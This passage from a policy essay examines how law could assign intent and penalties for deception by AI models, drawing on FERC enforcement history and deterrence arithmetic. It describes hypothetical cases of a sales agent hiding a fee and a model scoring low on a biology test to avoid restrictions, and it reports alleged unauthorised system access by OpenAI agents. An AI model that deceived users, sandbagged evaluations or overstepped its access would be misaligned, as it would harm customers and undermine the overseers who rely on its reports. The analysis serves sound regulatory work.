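A law that treated such reasoning as proof of intent would give every developer a financial motive to do deliberately what Google did by accident. If they did, investigators would lose some of their best leads, and the models might go on misleading people. Innocent-looking reasoning would also be weak evidence that a model had no intent to manipulate.

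The reasoning is still useful evidence of what the company knew. If staff read the sentence about the fee in March and left the agent running until June, a court can consider their state of mind instead of the model's. A regulator could also require developers to disclose whether they had rewarded or penalised written reasoning in training, since that affects how far anyone should trust it.

### Three substitutes for intent

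*Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) describes several ways to attribute intent to an AI system. A court could look to the designer's aims, the product's purpose, the user's intention, or the effects that someone should have foreseen, as in negligence. A rule for frontier developers could likewise depend on what the company knew or what effect the model had. Alternatively, it could depend on tests of how the model itself behaves when it has something to gain.

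Each of these would be a proxy, something easier to prove that stands in for what the law is meant to address. *The Governance Misspecification Problem*, from the Institute for Law & AI, gives an example of a proxy failing. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit. The Soviet Union then developed missiles that entered an orbital path but came down before completing a full orbit, so they did not break the treaty. A company's lawyers may look for similar gaps in any proxy for intent.

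The most familiar substitute is the company's own knowledge or recklessness. Courts already know how to judge whether managers knew about a problem or consciously ignored a substantial risk, and companies that took reasonable care are unlikely to be held liable. But under this test, a company that never examines its sales agent's conversations may be safer in court than one that examines them and is slow to act. A legislature can reduce this advantage by requiring companies to test for deception, so that failing to test is itself a violation.

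Investigators could instead test the model under matched conditions, using pairs of situations that are the same except that misleading someone would help the model reach its goal in only one of them. If the model misleads people much more often in that situation, investigators would treat the deception as purposeful. Carroll and colleagues discuss a similar approach to intent, which is to change how a system's actions affect the world and see whether its behaviour adapts.

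Akbulut and colleagues compared how Gemini behaved when told to manipulate and when told not to deceive. A legal test would instead have to vary what the model stood to gain while keeping its instructions about honesty the same.

Matched tests miss models that mislead people equally often whether or not they gain anything, which may happen when a model has learned to mislead from its training data. Such a model would show no difference between the conditions, although its users would be just as badly misled. The tests also depend on the model treating the simulated situations as real.

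The third substitute is effect alone, which makes a company responsible if people relied on a false impression, whatever anyone knew or intended. The draft SAFE AI Act takes a related approach and would, according to Hashim and colleagues, make developers liable for unintended actions their models take against third parties. Judging by effect is a reasonable way to decide who should pay for a loss, since the developer can do more than the victim to prevent it. It is harsher as a basis for punishment, because even a careful company's model will sometimes get a fact wrong. It also doesn't cover a deception that fails or that nobody has yet acted on.

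### A sample rule and three cases

The following rule is an illustration, not a proposal in any bill:

> A company must not give a materially false impression to a user, an assessor, a regulator or a market, either directly or through an AI model it develops or operates. A statement, an omission or a performance on a test can give a false impression.

It needs one more sentence to settle when the company is responsible. Each substitute for intent supplies a different one:

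- The company is responsible if it knew about the conduct or consciously ignored a substantial risk of it.
- The company is responsible if the model gives false impressions substantially more often when they serve its goal.
- The company is responsible if someone relied on the false impression and made a different decision because of it.

In the phone company example, the sales agent signs up 10,000 customers in its first month and doesn't tell 2,400 of them about the $12 fee. Nobody told it to hide the fee, and nobody has complained yet because the first bills haven't gone out.

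Under the knowledge version, the phone company is probably not responsible yet, but it will be if it leaves the agent running once the bills go out and complaints arrive. Under the matched version, investigators simulate 1,000 sales in which the agent's goal is to sign people up, and 1,000 that are identical except that its goal is to find each customer the cheapest plan. The agent omits the fee in 24 percent of the first group and 3 percent of the second. Chance alone would typically produce a gap of only about 1.5 percentage points, so the company is responsible. Under the effect version, the company is responsible to every customer who would have refused the contract if they had known about the fee.

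The second company tests an unreleased model's knowledge of dangerous biology. Its safety framework requires restrictions on any model that scores above 75 percent. The model scores 61 percent when a high score would lead to restrictions. It would score 84 percent if nothing depended on the result, but the developer hasn't tested it under that condition.

The developer doesn't know about the difference, so it isn't responsible under the knowledge version unless it ignored a warning. The effect version doesn't apply until someone relies on the score, for example by releasing the model without restrictions, which may be too late. Only the matched version reveals the problem in time. Investigators would also need to rule out simpler explanations for the 23-point gap. If they told the model about the restrictions in a notice, they could run it again with an irrelevant notice of the same length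 to check whether the extra text had just distracted it.

SB 53 might not require a report even after the developer discovered the gap. The original biology test wasn't designed to elicit deception, so the exclusion shouldn't apply to it. But the developer could argue that it saw evidence of deception only in the later comparison, which was designed to reveal it. To prevent that argument, the exclusion could state that it doesn't cover deception in an ordinary test, however the developer learns of it.

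The third company runs the hacking test ten times, gets nine scores above the danger threshold of 20, and files only the one below it. The model hasn't misled anyone, because its scores vary for ordinary reasons and it would behave the same way whatever the company stood to gain. The matched version therefore clears the company, even though this is the most deliberate deception of the three. Under the knowledge version, the company is clearly responsible, because its staff saw all ten scores and chose one. Under the effect version, its responsibility depends on whether the regulator would have acted differently if it had seen the other nine.

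| Case | Company's knowledge or recklessness | Model's behaviour in matched conditions | Effect alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sales agent hides a fee, before any complaints | Probably not responsible | Responsible | Responsible to customers who would have refused |
| Model scores lower to avoid restrictions, before the developer compares results | Not responsible, unless it ignored a warning | Responsible | Not responsible until someone relies on the score |
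| Developer files only its best run | Responsible | Not responsible | Responsible only if the other scores would have changed a decision |

None of the three definitions works well in every case, so a legislature would do better to use each for a different purpose. Knowledge or recklessness is the fairest basis for punishing a company. A large gap between matched conditions could oblige the company to report the problem, correct it and repeat any test that the model may have distorted. The company would face a penalty only if it failed to do these things, so it could look for gaps without being punished for finding them. The definition based on effect could be used to determine who compensates customers, even when everyone at the company acted carefully.

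The first and second cases also differ in who controls the model. The phone company set the sales agent's goal, but another company may have trained the model. If the agent hides fees only because of the phone company's instructions, the phone company should correct them. If the same model hides fees for banks and airlines too, its developer is better placed to fix it. Investigators could find out which is true by running the matched test with instructions from several of the developer's business customers.

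They would need the same version of the model that misled people, but developers often update or retire their models. The rule would therefore have to require developers to keep a working copy of each version, and the instructions it ran under, for as long as anyone could still bring a case.

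## Who should enforce, and what penalties deter

A ban on false filings achieves little unless somebody looks for them. FERC set up a separate oversight and investigations office in 2002, after the California electricity crisis. In 2005 Congress raised the maximum penalty for breaking the electricity rules from $10,000 to $1 million a day for each violation. FERC's office is the most complete American model for an AI enforcement unit, and its record in court shows the obstacles such a unit would face.

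### FERC's enforcement office

The office has three divisions. FERC's *2025 Report on Enforcement* (2025) gives these figures for the year to September 2025.

| Division | What its staff do | Results in fiscal year 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Investigations | Investigate suspected violations, negotiate settlements, go to court | 24 investigations opened, 17 closed without action, 11 settled for $36.6 million |
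| Audits and Accounting | Check companies' records against the rules | 10 audits, 63 findings of noncompliance, about $80 million in refunds and other recoveries |
| Analytics and Surveillance | Screen trading data for suspicious patterns | 3,700 reviews, 60 deeper inquiries, 11 referrals to investigators |

The auditors choose companies by risk, so a company may face an audit even if nobody suspects it of anything. In 2025 the audits recovered more than twice as much money as the settlements. An AI regulator would probably depend on audits even more. FERC says its analysts can apply 35 statistical indicators to trades in 59 regions and market hubs, but AI developers produce no comparable stream of transactions.

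Of the 11 investigations the office settled in 2025, five involved section 35.41(b), which requires accurate communications and applies without proof of intent, while only two involved the anti-manipulation rule. One battery operator, for example, gave California's grid operator misleading information about how much charge it had. An AI enforcement unit would probably also spend more of its time on inaccurate reports than on fraud.

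A case can begin with FERC's own surveillance, a grid operator's market monitor, a whistleblower or a company that reports itself. If investigators find a violation that deserves a penalty, they show the company their preliminary findings, and the company can respond with more facts. The investigators then need the enforcement director's permission to negotiate. The commissioners must approve any settlement and publish their reasons.

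If the talks fail, the staff can ask the commissioners to order the company to explain why it shouldn't pay. From then on the commissioners act as neutral judges, and the investigators can't advise them in private. An AI agency that both investigated and judged developers would need the same separation.

FERC is lenient with companies that report their own violations. In fiscal year 2025, it received 153 new self-reports and closed 163, some from earlier years, without further action (Morgan Lewis' *FERC Releases Enforcement Report for Fiscal Year 2025*, 2025). Two years earlier, it closed 125 of 148 without action because the companies had reported promptly and corrected the mistake (Mondaq's *FERC Issues 2023 Enforcement Report*).

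FERC's penalty guidelines also give discounts for effective compliance programmes and prompt self-reporting. For a violation with a base penalty of $10 million, a company with the standard culpability score would face between $10 million and $20 million. If it qualified for both discounts, the range would fall to between $500,000 and $2 million. The same discounts would suit AI developers because they give companies a reason to look for violations. But the discount for a compliance programme has to depend on whether the programme works, or companies will adopt one on paper and not follow it.

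In November 2026 FERC's staff explained how this applies to companies that trade with AI. Baker Botts' *For The First Time, FERC Provides Compliance Guidance* (2026) reports that using AI is not a defence to a manipulation charge and does not remove the intent requirement. The staff recommend that companies test AI-generated strategies on past market data, audit them, and keep the prompts and instructions they used. They also expect to judge intent partly by how people trained and monitored the system. A company that never monitored its trading agent would therefore struggle to claim innocence.

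### How penalties shrink in court

In July 2013 FERC ordered Barclays to pay a $435 million penalty and give up $34.9 million in profits. It had found that the bank's traders deliberately lost money on electricity trades in the western states to benefit larger financial positions. Barclays refused to pay, so FERC sued. In 2017 a federal judge ruled that FERC would have to prove its case at a full trial, and later that year the two sides settled. Barclays gave up $35 million in profits, about what FERC had originally ordered, and paid a $70 million penalty, which was 84 percent less than the original.

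Settlements can reduce proposed penalties by more than this. In 2016 FERC proposed $213.6 million in penalties against an American subsidiary of the French energy company Total and its affiliates for allegedly manipulating natural gas prices. The case settled for $5 million after nearly nine years, two lawsuits and a change of judge.

Powhatan Energy Fund, a small trading firm, paid even less. In 2015, FERC ordered it to pay $16.8 million in penalties and give up $3.5 million in profits. Powhatan fought the order for almost seven years and then filed for bankruptcy. FERC won by default in 2023, the first final judgment by a federal district court against a company that FERC had found to have manipulated a market. FERC expects to collect about $25,000, or 12 cents for every $100 owed.

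A company deciding whether to break a rule will consider what it would eventually pay, not the penalty first announced. These cases don't prove that the original penalties were right, since a court might have rejected FERC's evidence.

In April 2026 FERC ordered American Efficient, which sold energy savings to grid operators, to pay $722 million in penalties and return $410 million in profits, after finding that the savings were fake. The order came nearly five years after the investigation opened (National Law Review's *FERC Imposes $1.1 Billion Penalty for Alleged 'Brazen' Capacity Market Fraud*, 2026). The penalty equals about 80 percent of the $899.8 million that, by Morgan Lewis's count, FERC negotiated in settlement penalties from 2007 to September 2025. But American Efficient insists that the grid operators got what they paid for, and it can still fight the order in court (E&E News'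 *FERC slaps energy efficiency company with record $1.1B fine*).

Federal agencies have also lost some of their power to impose fines themselves. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a defendant facing civil penalties for securities fraud has a right to a jury trial, so the SEC can't use its own judges for such cases. Baker Botts concludes that only a federal court can now make the final decision in a contested manipulation case under FERC's rule, with a jury if the defendant wants one. A new federal AI agency would probably face the same limit if it accused a developer of fraud. Its investigators would need evidence that a jury could follow, which is another reason to make companies keep detailed logs.

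### The enforcers available for AI

Several bodies enforce or could enforce rules against AI developers. The original FRONTIER Act would create the Commerce unit listed in the table.

| Enforcer | How it gets evidence | Staff and money | Who controls it |
|---|---|---|---|
| State attorney general | Subpoenas and lawsuits | Lawyers who handle many kinds of case | Voters, in California, New York and Illinois |
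| New York's office in the Department of Financial Services | Developers' filings, under rules it can expand | A new unit in an established financial regulator | A superintendent whom the governor appoints |
| Commerce Department unit | Filings, plus assessors' full reports and supporting material | Fees cover the cost of registration | The Secretary of Commerce, whom the president can fire |
| EU AI Office | Demands for documents and direct evaluation of models | More than 125 staff in 2025, across all its work | The European Commission |
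| Industry body | Audits that members must accept | Members' fees | Its board, under a public agency |

State attorneys general have a big advantage because they don't answer to the president. California's attorney general also has broad powers to demand documents, but most of the office's lawyers have no experience with training runs or model tests.

New York's Department of Financial Services knows how to supervise rich companies with complicated internal systems, and it has control over banks through their licences. But New York law doesn't give the state's new AI office that kind of control over developers.

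The Commerce unit would have better technical help, since CAISI is in the same department. But CAISI is small, and Congress set aside at most $10 million for its predecessor in 2024. Under the U.S. House of Representatives text, the unit's head, an Under Secretary, couldn't sue anyone. The federal Attorney General would have to bring the case and might decide not to.

The bill partly solves this by letting state attorneys general opt in to receive developers' incident reports and summaries of internal risks, and to sue for the same penalties. But if the federal Attorney General then sued over the same violations, the state's case would have to stop. It could resume if the federal case ended without a binding decision on the merits. A federal official who wanted to protect a company could therefore sue, settle for a small penalty, and probably leave the state with no case to pursue. Congress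 could prevent this by requiring a judge to hear the state's objections before approving a settlement.

An industry body can inspect its members often, but it may need a public agency when they lie. In 2020 NERC's regional partner in the western states audited the Los Angeles Department of Water and Power. According to Mondaq's *FERC Fines Electric Utility For Providing False Information To NERC Regional Entity*, the utility left relevant material out of its answers and falsely claimed to be unable to find it. Senior staff knew, and an outside consultant had warned that the omission might look like hiding information.

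The utility reported itself three years later. FERC investigated and in October 2025 approved a $350,000 penalty and several years of compliance reports, though the utility neither admitted nor denied the violations. The body that ran the audit had the right to demand answers but apparently didn't discover the deception itself. An industry body for AI would need access to developers' systems as well as their answers.

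### Independence from the president

Congress tried to protect FERC from political pressure. Its five commissioners serve staggered terms, no more than three can belong to one party, and the statute lets a president remove them only for misconduct or neglect. That protection now looks weaker. In February 2025 President Trump ordered independent agencies to submit major regulations to the White House, and the next month he fired two members of the Federal Trade Commission. American Efficient has tried to use this against FERC by arguing that the commissioners aren't really independent of the president, according to E&E News.

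New leadership can also change how much an agency enforces, even if the law stays the same. The SEC brought 784 enforcement actions in fiscal year 2023 and 348 in 2026, the fewest in more than three decades, according to National Law Review's *2026 SEC Enforcement Results* (2026). The SEC says it now prioritizes the quality of its cases over their number. That may be reasonable, but it gives companies less reason to fear enforcement for less serious violations.

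No American design fully solves this problem for AI. The safest arrangement is probably to have both a federal enforcement unit with technical staff and state attorneys general who can use its evidence if the federal government does nothing. Companies would object that they might face several lawsuits over one mistake. A cap on the combined penalties would answer most of that objection.

The EU's commissioners must act independently of national governments, but the Commission that fines AI developers also negotiates trade with the United States. A developer can appeal a fine to the EU's Court of Justice, which can cancel, reduce or increase it.

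### What the laws allow them to charge

| Law or bill | Violation | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Breach by a large developer | $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Breach by a large developer | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
| EU AI Act | Breach of the duties for general-purpose models | 3 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
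| EU AI Act | Use of a banned practice, such as harmful manipulation | 7 percent of worldwide annual revenue or €35 million, whichever is higher |
| FRONTIER Act (original) | No current registration | $10,000 a day |
| FRONTIER Act (original) | Breach of the reporting, audit or assessment duties | $1 million per violation for each day |
| FRONTIER Act (original) | Breach of an emergency order | $10 million per violation for each day; for a wilful breach, also a criminal fine of up to $1 million and 10 years in prison |

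The figures for emergency orders come from a summary of the U.S. House bill. Under SB 53, the total penalty depends heavily on what counts as one violation. If a developer skips the same promised test for five models, the state could argue for five violations and the developer for one. The FRONTIER Act partly settles this by counting each day of a violation separately. That works well for a report that is never filed, but it is less clear how many days to count for a single false statement.

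### When a fine deters

A company that cares only about money will break a rule if it expects to gain more than it expects to pay. The expected payment is the penalty multiplied by the probability that the company has to pay it. A fine deters such a company only if

penalty × probability of detection > gain.

Suppose a developer has $5 billion in annual revenue, or about $96 million a week. Its safety framework requires a test that would delay a new model by a week and cost the developer a week's revenue. The developer could skip the test and claim to have done it. The table shows how likely detection would have to be for each penalty to deter this.

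| Penalty | Total | Probability of detection needed |
|---|---|---|
| $1 million | $1 million | Cannot deter |
| $1 million a day for 7 days | $7 million | Cannot deter |
| $1 million a day for 200 days | $200 million | 48 percent |
| 3 percent of revenue | $150 million | 64 percent |
| 3 percent of revenue, plus repayment of the gain | $246 million | 39 percent |

A $1 million cap would not deter the company even if the state were certain to detect the violation, because the company would still gain $95 million after paying the fine. Prosecutors would need to prove 97 separate violations to cancel the gain.

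The assumed loss from delay is high, because a developer usually keeps selling its older models while it tests a new one. It might lose only a tenth of a week's revenue, or $9.6 million. A fine of 3 percent would then deter it if the chance of detection were above 6.4 percent, but a fine capped at $1 million would still be too small to deter it.

A percentage fine also rises with a company's revenue. A week is 1.9 percent of a year, so a 3 percent fine requires a detection rate of 64 percent to deter skipping the test, whether annual revenue is $5 billion or $50 billion. A fixed cap deters less as revenue rises. For the larger company, a $1 million fine would be about 0.1 percent of what it gained by skipping the test.

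Litigation weakens deterrence further. If the 3 percent fine shrank in court by the same proportion as the Barclays penalty, the developer would pay about $24 million instead of $150 million. That is less than the gain, so the fine wouldn't deter the developer even if it were certain to be fined. A fine paid ten years later also deters less than the same fine paid now.

Nobody knows how likely AI developers' violations are to be detected. FERC doesn't know this for electricity traders either, since it can't count the violations it never finds. But a legislature can make detection more likely by giving assessors access to test records and protecting whistleblowers. Doubling the chance of detection deters as much as doubling the fine, and courts have less opportunity to undo it.

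The formula leaves out some reasons to obey the law. A company that lies about a safety test may lose customers, employees and investors, and many managers obey the law even when they could profit from breaking it. These reasons are probably strongest for a well-known developer with a reputation for caution. A developer that is running out of money and trying to catch up has less to lose, so the law should set penalties that would deter such a company.

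Higher penalties can also delay warnings. If an honest mistake in an incident report could cost a company $150 million, its lawyers would insist on checking every sentence before the report went out. The heaviest penalties should apply to deliberate lies and concealment, with much lower ones for errors that a company corrects itself.

### Remedies other than fines

The simplest addition to a fine is repayment of whatever the company gained from the violation, which lawyers call disgorgement. In the invented case, adding it to the fine lowers the detection rate needed to deter a violation from 64 to 39 percent. Disgorgement alone is too weak, because a company that only has to return its gain when caught loses nothing by trying.

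FERC often makes companies both return money and pay a fine, but the fine can be small. JD Supra's *Avoiding Enforcement Risk* (2026) describes a settlement with Green Mountain, a company that gave New England's grid operator false or misleading information about outages. Green Mountain returned about $94,800 and paid a $32,500 penalty. By the same arithmetic, those terms would deter a purely selfish company only if it expected FERC to catch it about three times out of four.

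Repayment is harder to calculate for AI developers than for electricity traders, whose gains show up in market records. A developer may gain by releasing a model before a rival does, and a court would have to estimate how many customers the early release won and how long they stayed. A law could avoid this dispute by setting a default repayment, such as all revenue from the model until the company completes the missing test.

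Green Mountain also accepted two years of compliance monitoring, with a possible third. Under a stricter version, the regulator would choose an independent monitor to work inside the company at the company's expense. If an AI developer had lied about its tests, the monitor could watch the next few rounds and report directly to officials. This would be expensive and intrusive, but it would raise the chance of detecting another violation at the company that had given the most reason for doubt.

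Suspension can hurt a large company more than a fine. In 2014 New York's Department of Financial Services punished the French bank BNP Paribas for handling payments that broke American sanctions. The bank had to pay a large fine, part with 13 employees, and stop clearing dollar payments for certain business lines for a year, while the rest of the bank kept operating. A regulator could similarly stop an AI developer from selling a model for cybersecurity work, or from using it to automate research, while ordinary customers kept their access.

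A suspension order still needs a penalty for defying it. The hypothetical developer earns about $13.7 million a day. If all of that came from one model, the FRONTIER Act's fine of $10 million a day for defying an emergency order would cost the developer less than switching the model off, and the bill's prison terms would matter more than its fines as a deterrent.

Fines on a company fall mainly on its shareholders, who may not have known about the violation, while the managers who broke the rule keep their bonuses. Regulators therefore also pursue individuals. In the Powhatan case, the trader Alan Chen agreed to stay out of the markets FERC regulates for two years. In 2025, FERC also won a court judgment of about $2.3 million against Philip Mango, after finding that his company had collected payments on behalf of electricity customers who had never agreed to take part.

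The SEC calls individual accountability one of its most effective deterrents, and two-thirds of its standalone cases in fiscal year 2026 charged at least one person, according to The Legal 500's *SEC Announces Enforcement Results For Fiscal Year 2026* (2026). SB 53's penalty clause applies only to the company. Personal penalties would be fairest if a named officer had to sign each filing, because investigators wouldn't need to determine which of 50 people had decided to leave something out. Personal penalties should also require proof that the officer knew the filing was false or recklessly ignored the signs, because careful people might otherwise refuse the job.

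### California's suit against OpenAI

California's case against OpenAI over the Hugging Face break-in will test how far an attorney general can get without using SB 53.

California's claim under its Unfair Competition Law, which bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, alleges that OpenAI made deceptive promises about safety and let its agents enter other organisations' systems without permission. Those systems allegedly included Australian government websites, where the agents reached non-public data in June 2026, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures* (2026).

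To win the public nuisance claim, the state must persuade the court that OpenAI's testing harms or endangers a considerable number of people, and that the harm outweighs the social value of testing this way. The Attorney General's office argues that the attack was "entirely foreseeable" because OpenAI knowingly tested dangerous models in a flawed environment (Los Angeles Times, *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public*, 2026). OpenAI has called the attack a warning for the whole world and says it has since strengthened its controls.

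California courts have accepted ambitious nuisance claims. Several counties and cities used the same theory against companies that had promoted lead paint for use in homes, and won. The first sued in 2000, but the companies didn't agree to pay the final $305 million until 2019, and a frontier developer might release dozens of models in that time.

The state is asking for a $2,500 penalty from each defendant per violation. If the court counted one violation for each of the roughly 80 incidents OpenAI reported, the two named defendants would owe a total of $400,000, less than SB 53's maximum penalty for a single breach. But courts can count violations in other ways. In 2022 a California appeals court upheld $302 million in penalties against Johnson & Johnson for misleading marketing of pelvic implants, at $1,250 for each of about 240,000 violations. If the judge in the OpenAI case counted 100,000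 misled customers as separate violations, the maximum would be $250 million for each defendant.

The state also wants OpenAI to return money it acquired through unfair competition. It is seeking an order to change the company's practices as well, and that order could matter more than any payment. According to Engadget's *California sues OpenAI after that Hugging Face rogue hacking incident* (2026), the suit would force OpenAI to install monitoring systems and secure its testing environments.

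That would give California a safety standard that SB 53 doesn't contain, but it would bind only one company. A judge would also have to decide what counts as a secure environment for models that can find unknown flaws in software, and keep revising the answer as the models improved. Courts can appoint experts to help, but a permanent enforcement unit would already employ them and could apply what it learned at OpenAI to the other developers.
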